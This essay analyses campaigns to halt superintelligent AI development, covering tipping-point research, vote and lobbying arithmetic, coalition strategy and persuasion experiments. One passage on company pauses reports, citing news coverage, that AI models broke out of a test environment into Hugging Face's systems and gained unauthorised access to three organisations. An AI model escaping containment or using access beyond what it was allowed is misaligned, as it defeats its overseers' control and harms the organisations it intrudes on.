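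PauseAI UK has its own threshold model, in which the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. It expects progress in AI to push more people past their thresholds. If the model is right, a slow start is no reason to despair. Only about 2% of people are worried when the evidence is two standard deviations below what the average person needs, but this rises to 16% at one standard deviation below and 50% at the average. People in this model react to AI but not to each other, so there is no critical mass, and the movement would stop growing if AI stopped improving.

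### The 10% and 25% tipping points

Two studies of tipping points give numbers that people often apply to politics. Jierui Xie and colleagues got 10% from a computer simulation in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011). Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. Everyone starts with B except a small committed minority, who hold A and never change. At every step, the program picks a speaker and a listener at random, and the speaker voices an opinion. If the listener already holds it, both drop any other opinion. If not, the listener adds it to the one they have.

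When the committed minority is smaller than about 10%, the time until everyone holds A grows exponentially with the size of the population, so a country of millions would effectively never reach that point. Above 10%, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so going from a thousand people to a million doubles it.

The simulated majority, though, has no reason to hold B and will give it up after a couple of conversations. When Xie and colleagues added a group committed to B in a later study, the population could stay divided indefinitely if both committed groups were large enough. A campaign to halt AI development would certainly face such a group, since many people have built their careers or put their savings into the technology.

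In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 25% from an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups. In each round, players met in pairs, looked at a photograph of a stranger and each suggested a name for the person. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. After each group had settled on one name, the researchers sent in confederates who always suggested the same alternative. Most of the group switched to it when confederates made up about a quarter or more of the group, but the old name survived when there were fewer.

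The players had no stake in the old name and only wanted to match their partners, so once enough others had switched, each remaining player earned more by switching too. During a halt, AI companies would have the opposite incentive, because the last one to carry on would have the market to itself. An executive who was sure that superintelligence would kill everyone would not be tempted to carry on, but the campaigns can't count on executives being sure of that. So even if support for a halt spread through the public the way a new name spread through one of Centola's groups, governments would still have to enforce the halt against companies with a great deal of money to lose.

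Tipping points may matter more for the first two steps, awareness and belief. Centola studied conventions, and one convention is whether a person can mention human extinction at dinner without embarrassment. But between a quarter and a third of Americans already strongly believe in the danger, and they haven't persuaded everyone else. They differ from Centola's confederates, who pushed the new name in every round. A comparable minority in the United States would be 85 million people who brought up AI at every opportunity.

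### Counting votes

In a democracy, we can also estimate the number from the votes a halt would need. The most demanding standard would be a majority of voters, which in the 2024 presidential election would have been nearly 78 million people. But the United States has no national referendums, so supporters couldn't vote for a halt directly. They would need 218 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives and, for most bills, 60 of the 100 senators, plus the president's signature. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate.

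A much smaller number of voters can decide who holds those seats. Each voter who switches from the winner to the runner-up cuts the margin by two votes, so the result changes if the number who switch is just over half the margin. Republicans won the House in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, and their three closest victories had a combined margin of about 7,300 votes. If about 3,700 Republican voters in those districts had switched to the Democrats, Democrats would have won the majority.

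A campaign could not have known beforehand which 3,700 people to persuade, so it would have had to prepare in every district that might be close. Forty such districts with 3,000 voters in each would total 120,000 people, still only about 1% of Stop AI's target.

By this standard the campaigns may already have enough voters to matter in a few places. In The Argument's poll, roughly 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI as a top issue. In a district where 350,000 people vote, that would be about 7,000 people. If half of them would have voted for the candidate who favours a pause anyway, and the other 3,500 switched to that candidate because of AI, the margin would move by 7,000 votes, or two percentage points. Some districts, though not most, are that close.

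The calculation assumes that the two candidates disagree about AI, which they often won't. It also assumes that nobody switches the other way. A candidate who promised to halt AI development could lose voters who work at a data centre or worry more about China than about extinction, and only the net change matters. Finally, the calculation depends on a small number of people voting on this issue above all others. Many more people will tell a pollster they might do this than will actually do it.

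In the conversation with Krugman, Chenoweth says that even a single day of protest can modestly shift public opinion and turnout if very many people take part. In the American system, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, a modest shift can change the result.

### Counting letters

The smallest numbers come from congressional staff. In 2015 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, reported on a survey that asked staff how many similar comments on a social media post would make their office pay attention. About 80% said thirty or fewer. A member of the House represents roughly 780,000 people, so thirty is a tiny share. Thirty people in each of the 435 districts would come to 13,050, about a thousandth of Stop AI's 12 million.

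Getting a legislator's attention is much easier than getting her vote, however. In a survey the Foundation published in 2011, nearly all staff said that visits from constituents would have at least some influence on a legislator who was undecided, but only about half said the same of identical form emails. Both surveys rely on staff to describe their own offices, and people whose job is to answer constituents are unlikely to say they ignore them. The 2011 question was also limited to undecided legislators. Thirty letters might lead a congresswoman who has never thought about superintelligence to ask an aide for a briefing, but they probably wouldn't persuade her to defy her party's leadership and vote to close down one of the country's most valuable industries.

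The AI industry's supporters can write to Congress too. One member who had opposed the American sugar industry recalled that his phone rang for five weeks. Callers said they made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers and that he was threatening their jobs. Mayors called about the employers their towns depended on. If Congress seriously considered halting AI development, the electricians who wire data centres would presumably call as well.

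### Targets that the campaigns have set themselves

PauseAI UK cites the sugar lobby as a model for what it might become. In one of two scenarios it sketched in 2026, it has 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers, with twenty in each parliamentary constituency who email their MP and attend meetings together. The UK has 650 constituencies, so twenty in each would take 13,000 people, and 10,000 would give about fifteen. At the time, the group had about twenty volunteers who did more than three hours of organising a month, and perhaps a hundred who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Its director counted anyone who gave five hours a month towards the 10,000, which is a fairly generous definition of "highly dedicated". He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the world at roughly 20% with the group's current staff and funding, and around 50% with ten staff.

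The other scenario is a mass movement. Protests double in size every seven months, and then a serious but survivable AI catastrophe frightens millions. PauseAI UK calls a march in Westminster and a million people come. The prime minister has to respond and agrees to open negotiations for a global pause.

A million people would be about 1.4% of the British population, well short of 3.5%. Growing from 300 marchers to a million requires between eleven and twelve doublings, which would take until the end of 2032 at seven months each. PauseAI UK's director has said that people shouldn't treat seven months as a precise figure. The scenario also depends heavily on the catastrophe.

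One commenter put the probability of the whole scenario at 0.5% by multiplying three guesses: a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of the catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government responds as hoped. The director replied that the last two aren't independent, because a government would be much more likely to act after a catastrophe, and that he would put the chance of the catastrophe at 30%. He gave no exact figure for the government's response. If it were 50%, the total would be 7.5%. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, but both show how heavily the plan depends on a catastrophe that PauseAI UK can't bring about and presumably doesn't want.

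The weakest step in this argument may be the claim that a prime minister would have to respond to a million marchers. At least 750,000 people marched through London in February 2003 against the coming war in Iraq, and British troops joined the invasion the following month. The commenter also pointed out that a willing British government would still need enough leverage to bring about a treaty.

MIRI asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington for an international halt if 100,000 others pledge too. That number is about 0.03% of the US population, and less than a hundredth of what the 3.5% rule would require. The campaign page for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains the condition by saying that large marches can be powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". If the pledges never reach 100,000, the organisers will put their effort into something else.

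The condition is a neat answer to Granovetter's problem. Someone who would fly to Washington to join 100,000 people, but not 500, can commit now without anyone having to go first. The weakness is the one in Jackson's model. Typing an email address into a form takes so little effort that the organisers can't be sure how many of those who pledge would buy the plane ticket.

The designer of the pledge page explains why he chose 100,000 in *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*. He doubts that small protests achieve much, but thinks a crowd that size would show politicians that anyone who speaks out about extinction represents "a substantial mass of people" and isn't a lonely dissident. He hoped to raise the number of pledges from 711 to above 1,000 first, because he thought visitors would then start to believe the march might happen. By the end of May 2026 there were 1,056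 pledges, about 1% of the target.

Some readers wanted to start with a smaller number. One proposed a march of 10,000, perhaps in San Francisco, where more supporters live, because he thought each march would attract people to the next. He pointed to Moscow in 2011, where a first rally against electoral fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and a second was up to twice as large. The designer answered that a movement whose first rally draws 50,000 isn't comparable. He also expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, since both would mean recruiting far beyond the people who already work on AI safety, and he didn't want to ask famous supporters for the same favour twice. Another reader pointed out that Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone. *Go Mobilize*, an analysis of the protests against genetically modified crops, also concludes that small protests can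 work, because those protests got far more press coverage than their size would suggest.

None of them derived 100,000 from evidence. One reader, who would travel for a march of that size but not for one of 10,000, wondered whether 100,000 was the best number. He didn't know, but decided that it probably was, since people were already pledging.

The Future of Life Institute does not give a number. It would require "strong public buy-in" before a ban ends, but whoever is in power at the time would decide how much support is enough, and a government that wanted to resume development could choose a poll that favored doing so.

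## Which people would have to be persuaded: whole publics, chosen groups or a few decision-makers

Campaigners disagree about whom they need to persuade. PauseAI is trying to persuade ordinary people in as many countries as possible, while ControlAI approaches legislators one at a time. A few activists have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies. In principle, the presidents of the United States and China could agree between themselves to halt development. Smaller groups are easier to reach, but their members usually have more to lose from a halt than ordinary people do.

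### Whole publics in many countries

By mid-2026, PauseAI had national groups in more than fifteen countries and said it had spent under $600,000 since 2023. Each group runs its own campaigns but accepts common values, public positions and rules of conduct. The central organisation can stop a group from using the PauseAI name if it contradicts them. PauseAI stays out of party politics because it wants to reach critical mass within two or three years and doesn't think it can do that with only one side of the electorate.

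PauseAI works in many countries because countries are racing each other to develop AI. If American and Chinese politicians could each see a large movement in the other's country, they would find it harder to claim that the other side will never stop. Politicians also need support at home, and one member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support.

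The obvious gap is Asia, where PauseAI admits it has no organised presence. It says it is making contacts there and would concentrate on new Asian chapters if it had about $1 million a year. Until then, growth elsewhere could work against it. A movement that is strong in London and Paris but absent from Beijing pressures only one side of the race, and Chinese leaders might reasonably wait for the West to slow down first. PauseAI lists "West pauses, China wins" among the ways it could fail. It replies that it asks for a binding treaty and never for a unilateral pause, but that fits badly with its call for individual countries to pause now.

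Money could pay for chapters in Tokyo or Seoul, but probably not in China, where the government tolerates few independent political groups.

### What people in China think

Public support for a halt may be hard to win in China, where 87% of people said they trusted AI in a November 2025 poll by the communications firm Edelman, compared with 32% in the United States. PauseAI counters with a small study by Brauner and colleagues, who compared attitudes in China and Germany. The Chinese participants were fairly optimistic about AI overall, but they rated "AI more intelligent than humans" among the greatest risks. All of them gave the highest possible score to the risk of criminals misusing AI. Such unanimity usually means a very small sample, so the study is weak evidence about Chinese public opinion.

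Both results could be right. Someone can trust the AI on her phone, or trust her government to regulate AI companies, and still think superintelligence would be dangerous. She may also hesitate to criticise a technology that her government promotes. Neither result shows whether Chinese people would support a halt.

It is also unclear how much their support would matter. The Chinese government sometimes gives way to public anger. It dropped most of its Covid controls within weeks of the street protests of November 2022, although the virus was already getting past those controls and the economy was suffering. But the protesters were angry about lockdowns that already affected their lives, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet.

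Advocates of a halt have more existing concern to build on among China's scientists and officials. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most eminent computer scientists, has signed international statements proposing "red lines" for AI, as have Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen. In 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to keep AI safe, and China's 2025 safety framework added loss of human control to its list of risks. Yet in mid-2026 Beijing was reportedly preparing to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. The officials who worry about losing control of AI evidently haven't concluded that China should build less of it. If China ever joins a halt, the people who change their minds will probably number in the dozens.

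### A coalition of different worries

In countries with free elections, campaigners might not have to convince everybody about extinction. About twice as many Americans see a high risk of job losses from AI as see a high risk of extinction. Other people worry about the power of a few billionaires, what chatbots tell children, or a data centre planned near their homes. Religious leaders have their own concerns, and Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI and human dignity. A movement that included all these people would be far larger than one limited to those who fear extinction.

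Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement succeeded with this kind of mixture. She told Transformer that its many groups disagree about tactics but share the overall goal of slowing and reversing global warming. She wasn't sure that people with such different complaints about AI could ever agree on a goal.

The London march of February 2026 was a small test of whether people worried about AI's present harms would also support a pause. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against those harms, and each supplied about half of the 300 marchers. This was something of an achievement, because people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction have often treated each other as rivals. The day ended with a citizens' assembly. According to PauseAI, people who had come because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause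 on their own. But PauseAI is not a neutral source, and people who had just marched behind placards demanding a pause may have been unusually open to one.

Groups that work on other causes have also taken up the demand. The American environmental group Food & Water Watch has published a petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supporting the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. The petition opens with the risk of extinction and doesn't mention water. In Pittsburgh, a new coalition that wants a treaty between the United States and China has recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each.

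A coalition would also let campaigners start with something other than human extinction, which many people find hard to act on. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more than before. The fall is hard to reconcile with the Existential Risk Observatory's finding that more Americans now name AI unprompted, and it is so large that the questions may not have been comparable. Even if the fall is real, the survey doesn't show that the campaigners' message caused it.

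Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill the movement with passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He gave the example of data centres' water use, on which the two sides struggle to agree even about the facts.

A more serious difficulty is that a government can satisfy most of the coalition partners without halting AI development. Suppose Denise joins the coalition because she is afraid of losing her job. If her senator then offers three years of wage insurance to anyone who loses a job to AI, she may stop pushing for a halt.

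*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Campaigners for a halt can't safely claim these as victories, because Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash largely to electricity bills, noise and other local effects. The White House had already asked data centre operators to sign a pledge to protect households from higher bills, and President Trump had ordered data centres to pay energy dividends to their neighbours. These offers came too late or were too small for most of the voters. A more generous offer might win them over, which would let AI companies build faster.

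PauseAI US tries to prevent this by requiring agreement only on its demand. Felix De Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that people with any worry about AI are welcome if they agree with the group's proposed solutions. The international PauseAI tries to lead people from one worry to the next. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" begins with employment and moves on to catastrophe. The French chapter brought in six partner organisations and held demonstrations in three cities on the same day.

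ControlAI considers it a failure if its staff spend time promoting concerns about AI other than extinction, such as job losses or AI ethics. It argues that a halt would be expensive, so governments will look for cheaper alternatives, and only people who understand the danger of extinction will reject those alternatives. It cites environmentalists, who took in supporters with many different motives and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change.

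The AI Policy Institute's poll gives some support to ControlAI's position, since most voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban. A broad coalition could probably force politicians to do something about AI, but it would be much less reliable in the final negotiation, when the government offers each partner something other than a halt.

### Legislators, one meeting at a time

ControlAI started contacting British politicians in December 2024, without knowing any of them. Its staff write to lawmakers, ask for a meeting, explain the danger of extinction and invite them to sign a public statement. Staff later ask those who sign to speak publicly about the danger and eventually to act in Parliament. ControlAI counts how many lawmakers complete each stage, much as a sales team would, and even a recent graduate can work on improving one of the numbers. García Martínez briefed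 more than seventy lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

ControlAI believes most lawmakers have done nothing about the danger because nobody has told them about it. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay defending the programme, the group's founders recall that many experts warned them not to mention extinction to politicians because they wouldn't listen. Some recommended talking about current issues instead.

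Their warning seems to have been wrong. In an assessment of the programme, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 British lawmakers from several parties had signed by May 2026. About half of the lawmakers who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Both writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters in late July, when Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign.

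These lawmakers have not committed to voting for a halt, however. The statement they signed warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could sign it and still prefer safety standards to a ban, as most American voters do. And 32 of the 125 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which can't sign treaties. Of the other 93, about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, and the rest sit in the House of Lords. The success rate of one in two may also fall as the campaign grows, because lawmakers who accept a meeting about catastrophic AI risk are probably more open-minded on the subject than those who don't reply.

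To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. With roughly three people working on it, ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, faster than almost all the others. Meetings worked far better than letters. ControlAI's British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which brought in only five to ten signatures.

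But the campaigns that changed the law had much more public support. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The People's Pledge, which helped to bring about the referendum on leaving the European Union, began when 61% of the public already wanted one. Zero Hour has won the backing of 192 MPs for its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, four times as many as ControlAI has for its statement, but was still campaigning for the bill in 2026. Eight campaigns are too few to prove anything, and the comparison leaves out laws that passed without any campaign. Still, it gives ControlAI little reason to think that signatures alone will be enough.

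ControlAI has moved from collecting signatures to drafting legislation. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report from the international law firm Pinsent Masons, describes ControlAI's bill, which would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law without the government's support.

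In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, and Parliament held several hearings on the dangers of AI. Witnesses included ControlAI staff and the heads of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in both chambers in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House backers, wants it at the top of the Democrats' agenda when they take control of Congress.

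### ControlAI's price and odds

In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, ControlAI estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within the next few years, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%. It says in a footnote that these probabilities come "mostly" from "gut feeling". Several readers objected to putting such a number in the title of a request for money, and ControlAI changed the title.

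The same footnote lists six things that would have to go right. ControlAI would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, its cost estimates would have to hold, and it would have to keep raising money. AI would have to become one of the ten most important issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments would have to act on the danger of extinction without getting distracted. Finally, the United States, China and other powers would have to enforce a ban, or a coalition would have to be strong enough to deter the countries that refused.

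If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a 68% chance for the combined probability to be 10% (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). That seems too high for the last one. If the last has a 10% chance and the other five have 68% each, the combined probability falls to about 1.5%. One of the people who made the estimate deliberately avoided multiplying like this, because anyone can lower a probability by thinking of more steps. That is true, but a treaty with China is a real step.

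Even ControlAI doesn't expect to win by talking to legislators alone, judging by its proposed budget. About $16 million of the $50 million would go on advertising, enough for Americans to see its messages roughly two billion times. ControlAI would also hire about eighteen people to brief Congress. It hopes to have two million supporters within a year, and about 2% of its current supporters act when it emails them. If that rate held and all two million were American, one email would produce 40,000 messages, or about 90 for each member of the House. That is three times as many comments as most congressional staff said would get their office's attention.

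Some critics think that telling powerful people about superintelligence is dangerous. One reader of ControlAI's post pointed out that Elon Musk's fear of AI led him to help found OpenAI. The reader argued that politicians want power even more than entrepreneurs do, so a government that truly believed in superintelligence might race to build it as a weapon. The reader drew on Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who argued in 2003 that rich and powerful institutions would try to use advanced AI to protect their positions, and that only a strong public movement could make them serve everyone else.

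ControlAI replied that Musk's co-founder Sam Altman acted as entrepreneurs do, whereas a democratic government spreads its decisions over many people, which should favour caution. It also argued that superintelligence would be useless as a weapon because it would escape its builder's control. But a government has to be quite sure of that before it gives up the weapon. If it thought it had a 30% chance of staying in control, and that its rival was about to try building superintelligence, it might decide to go first. This possibility is a good reason to explain the danger very carefully. It is a weaker reason to tell the public instead of politicians, since politicians will hear anything the public hears.

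### People inside the companies

A halt wouldn't need a law if the people who build AI systems stopped building them. In 2025 several activists went on hunger strikes aimed at the companies instead of governments. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to keep coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

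Many insiders already share their fears. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose title suggests slowing down more than stopping. In September, as Jacob Coxon was resigning from Anthropic, other AI company employees called for a ban while keeping their jobs. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several supported the Sanders–Casar bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

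An employee who resigns may frighten the public, but the company can usually hire a replacement, and it loses someone who might have argued for caution. Half the research staff would be harder to replace if they refused to work, but like Granovetter's rioters, each may be waiting for others to go first. Their power to stop the work may also be shrinking. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), advocates of regulation worry that AI systems are doing more of the development work on their own.

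The companies have also stopped some work voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until late that month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools, until it was confident in new safeguards.

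These pauses followed a series of accidents; no mass movement forced them. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Executives can evidently stop work within days when they are frightened enough.

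But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to start again. The August pauses lasted weeks, while a halt might have to last decades, and they didn't oblige competitors to stop. Sanders's office said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their talk of pausing. That was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had just paused for two weeks, but none of the companies had given up the freedom to resume.

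### Presidents and chipmakers

In September 2026, six chief executives signed an agreement on AI with President Trump: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Together, the seven signatories could probably have halted most frontier AI development in the United States immediately. According to AP, they agreed mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

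A few people could also stop the industry through the chip supply chain. PauseAI wants to persuade Nvidia, TSMC or ASML to pause, either directly or through the governments with power over them. It doesn't estimate how quickly this would work.

Persuading a chip supplier to stop selling would probably work slowly, and the result would depend on which company stopped. If Nvidia stopped, Google could go on training its Gemini models on chips of its own design. If TSMC stopped, the effect would be greater, because it makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips. But companies could go on training models for years with the chips already in data centres. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already had, at least until they needed parts or repairs. Chinese factories can also make AI chips, though not as good or as many. Stopping the supply would limit how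 much AI companies could grow, which would help anyone who wants a slower pace. To stop training altogether, governments would also have to control the existing chips, as MIRI proposes.

None of the three companies has a commercial reason to try it, but their governments can order them to stop selling and have already done so on a smaller scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. There were no mass demonstrations for either policy. A small number of officials adopted them because they thought the technology was dangerous in the wrong hands.

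Those officials wanted their own side to win the race, though, and most politicians still do. When Huang appeared before American lawmakers in early December 2026, they were worried that powerful chips might reach Beijing. Export controls show that a few people can restrict the chip supply when they think it serves their country, but not that they would do so if it put their country at a disadvantage.

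ControlAI doubts that leaders would impose a halt unprompted. It argues that governments rarely take a bold position and follow it through by themselves, because their views come mostly from colleagues, advisers, the news and the public. A halt would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so a leader would need to feel pressure from many directions before agreeing to one.

Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, offers another explanation from his years in finance. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market, but one who loses money alone also loses his clients. Similarly, a president who lets companies build superintelligence can say that every other leader did too, but one who stops them bears the blame alone if China then overtakes the United States. A visible movement would give her people to share the blame with.

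This argument works better for some leaders than for others. Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the AI industry, which he regards as essential to global competition and the stock market. A president who thinks that way needs a reason to halt AI development before it matters whether others would join him. An intelligence briefing, a disaster or the fear of losing an election might give him one, and only the last depends on voters.

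### Whether mass persuasion is necessary

Mass persuasion isn't strictly necessary, since two presidents could agree on a halt. Campaigners who hope for a treaty with China accept this, perhaps without realizing it. If the Chinese government could sign a treaty without a mass movement at home, a great power can agree to stop without one. PauseAI concedes that governments have agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without strong public pressure, but argues that they will need that pressure to halt AI because far more money and power are at stake.

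Another supporter of ControlAI's plan made the bolder claim that mass awareness is an "absolute requirement", because the only plan for a lasting ban he had ever seen involved it. But the fact that he hasn't seen another plan doesn't show that no other plan could work.

A better argument for needing the public, at least in democracies, is that a halt would have to outlast the leaders who began it. A later president could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. A halt that lasted twenty years would have to survive five American presidential elections, and at each one AI companies would tell voters what they were missing. The leaders who signed it because a briefing frightened them would retire, and their successors might never have seen that briefing. Public support would then be needed to make ending the halt politically risky.

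A halt might not require a mass movement, since about half of Americans already prefer a pause to carrying on as before. Keeping their support would be harder once they had to give something up for it, and persuading a president who doesn't want a halt would be harder still. Small groups of insiders and officials can act quickly, but so far they have done so after an accident or to get ahead of a rival. Campaigners can't count on the right accident, so they have good reason to try to persuade the public, even though a halt could happen without that.

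## What changes people's minds about AI, and for how long

Researchers have often tested whether a message about AI changes people's answers immediately afterwards, but they have rarely checked whether the change lasts. Whether it lasts matters more to a campaign for a halt, because the halt might have to last through five presidential elections.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose a campaign shows 1,000 people a video about superintelligence, and the share who want a pause rises from 30% to 45%, a gain of 15 points. Some of the people who changed their answer would have done so anyway, because the first question set them thinking or because they saw something frightening in the news. To find out how many, researchers randomly assign people to see the video or to join a control group, which sees nothing or something irrelevant. If support in the control group rises from 30% to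 38%, the video's effect is 15 − 8 = 7 points.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a typical design with 1,500 participants. Some would watch a video about technology replacing workers, others would watch one about technology making workers more productive, and a control group would watch one about the Coase theorem, a result in economics about bargaining.

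Even in a study with a control group, people who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and may say it to be polite. The best check is to ask participants again some weeks later, when both politeness and alarm have had time to fade. This is expensive, and many participants don't come back.

### Early tests with articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory ran some of the first tests. In December 2022, for the study *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults and had each of ten groups of fifty read or watch one news item about AI and extinction. Participants answered the Observatory's usual question about the most likely causes of extinction before and after, and Georgiadis counted them as more aware if AI joined their list or moved up it.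 On average 40% became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven more items. An item from The Economist raised awareness in 52% of those shown it, compared with about 30% for each of two items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, while about 58% trusted Fox. Trust may explain the difference, though the items also differed in content.

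The same round tested support for the six-month pause the open letter had called for in March. The share who said AI companies should pause rose from 24% to 39%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium and Government Intervention*. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if companies didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. Fox News was the exception; support fell after its coverage.

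These are probably overestimates. The Observatory had no control group and asked its questions right after participants finished reading. Naming AI as a cause of extinction just after reading an article about it is partly a test of memory. Participants came from Prolific, and one reader pointed out that 74% of Prolific's American users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Other small tests have similar problems. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. But Wilson relied on participants to report how much their own minds had changed, and people are bad at judging that.

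*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. People who choose to spend an evening on that book aren't typical newcomers. Still, the pattern fits an observation in the online forum essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* that laypeople were surprisingly easy to convince and machine learning experts surprisingly hard.

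### Larger, randomised tests

The effects are smaller in studies with control groups. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a scale from 1 to 5, about as much as if one person in four had moved up one step. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

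Participants remained more worried about present harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than about extinction. Contrary to some critics' fears, the warnings about extinction didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms. In a coalition, then, members who talk about extinction probably don't undercut partners who talk about jobs.

Jobs may also be an easier topic to start with when persuading people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk got the weakest response, and those about jobs and children got the strongest. The researchers work for campaign and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious reason to prefer one of these themes.

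The most informative experiment so far was only about jobs. In late 2024 Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians either a short statement by an invented politician or no statement. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they paid it more attention than most political messages get. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 points and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A balanced statement, giving both hopes and fears, raised it by 4.0.

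However, the pessimistic statement didn't make people noticeably more willing to sign a petition, and the other two made them about 3 points less willing. Across the whole experiment, about 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The researchers had to put the link at the very end of the survey, when many participants must have been keen to leave. Even so, a campaign should expect that most people who say they will act won't follow through.

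### When the other side answers

If a halt were seriously debated, the AI industry would respond that China would win the race or that patients would miss out on cures. Battiston and colleagues tested an optimistic message about the economy, but the evidence on the China and medical arguments comes mostly from polls and focus groups.

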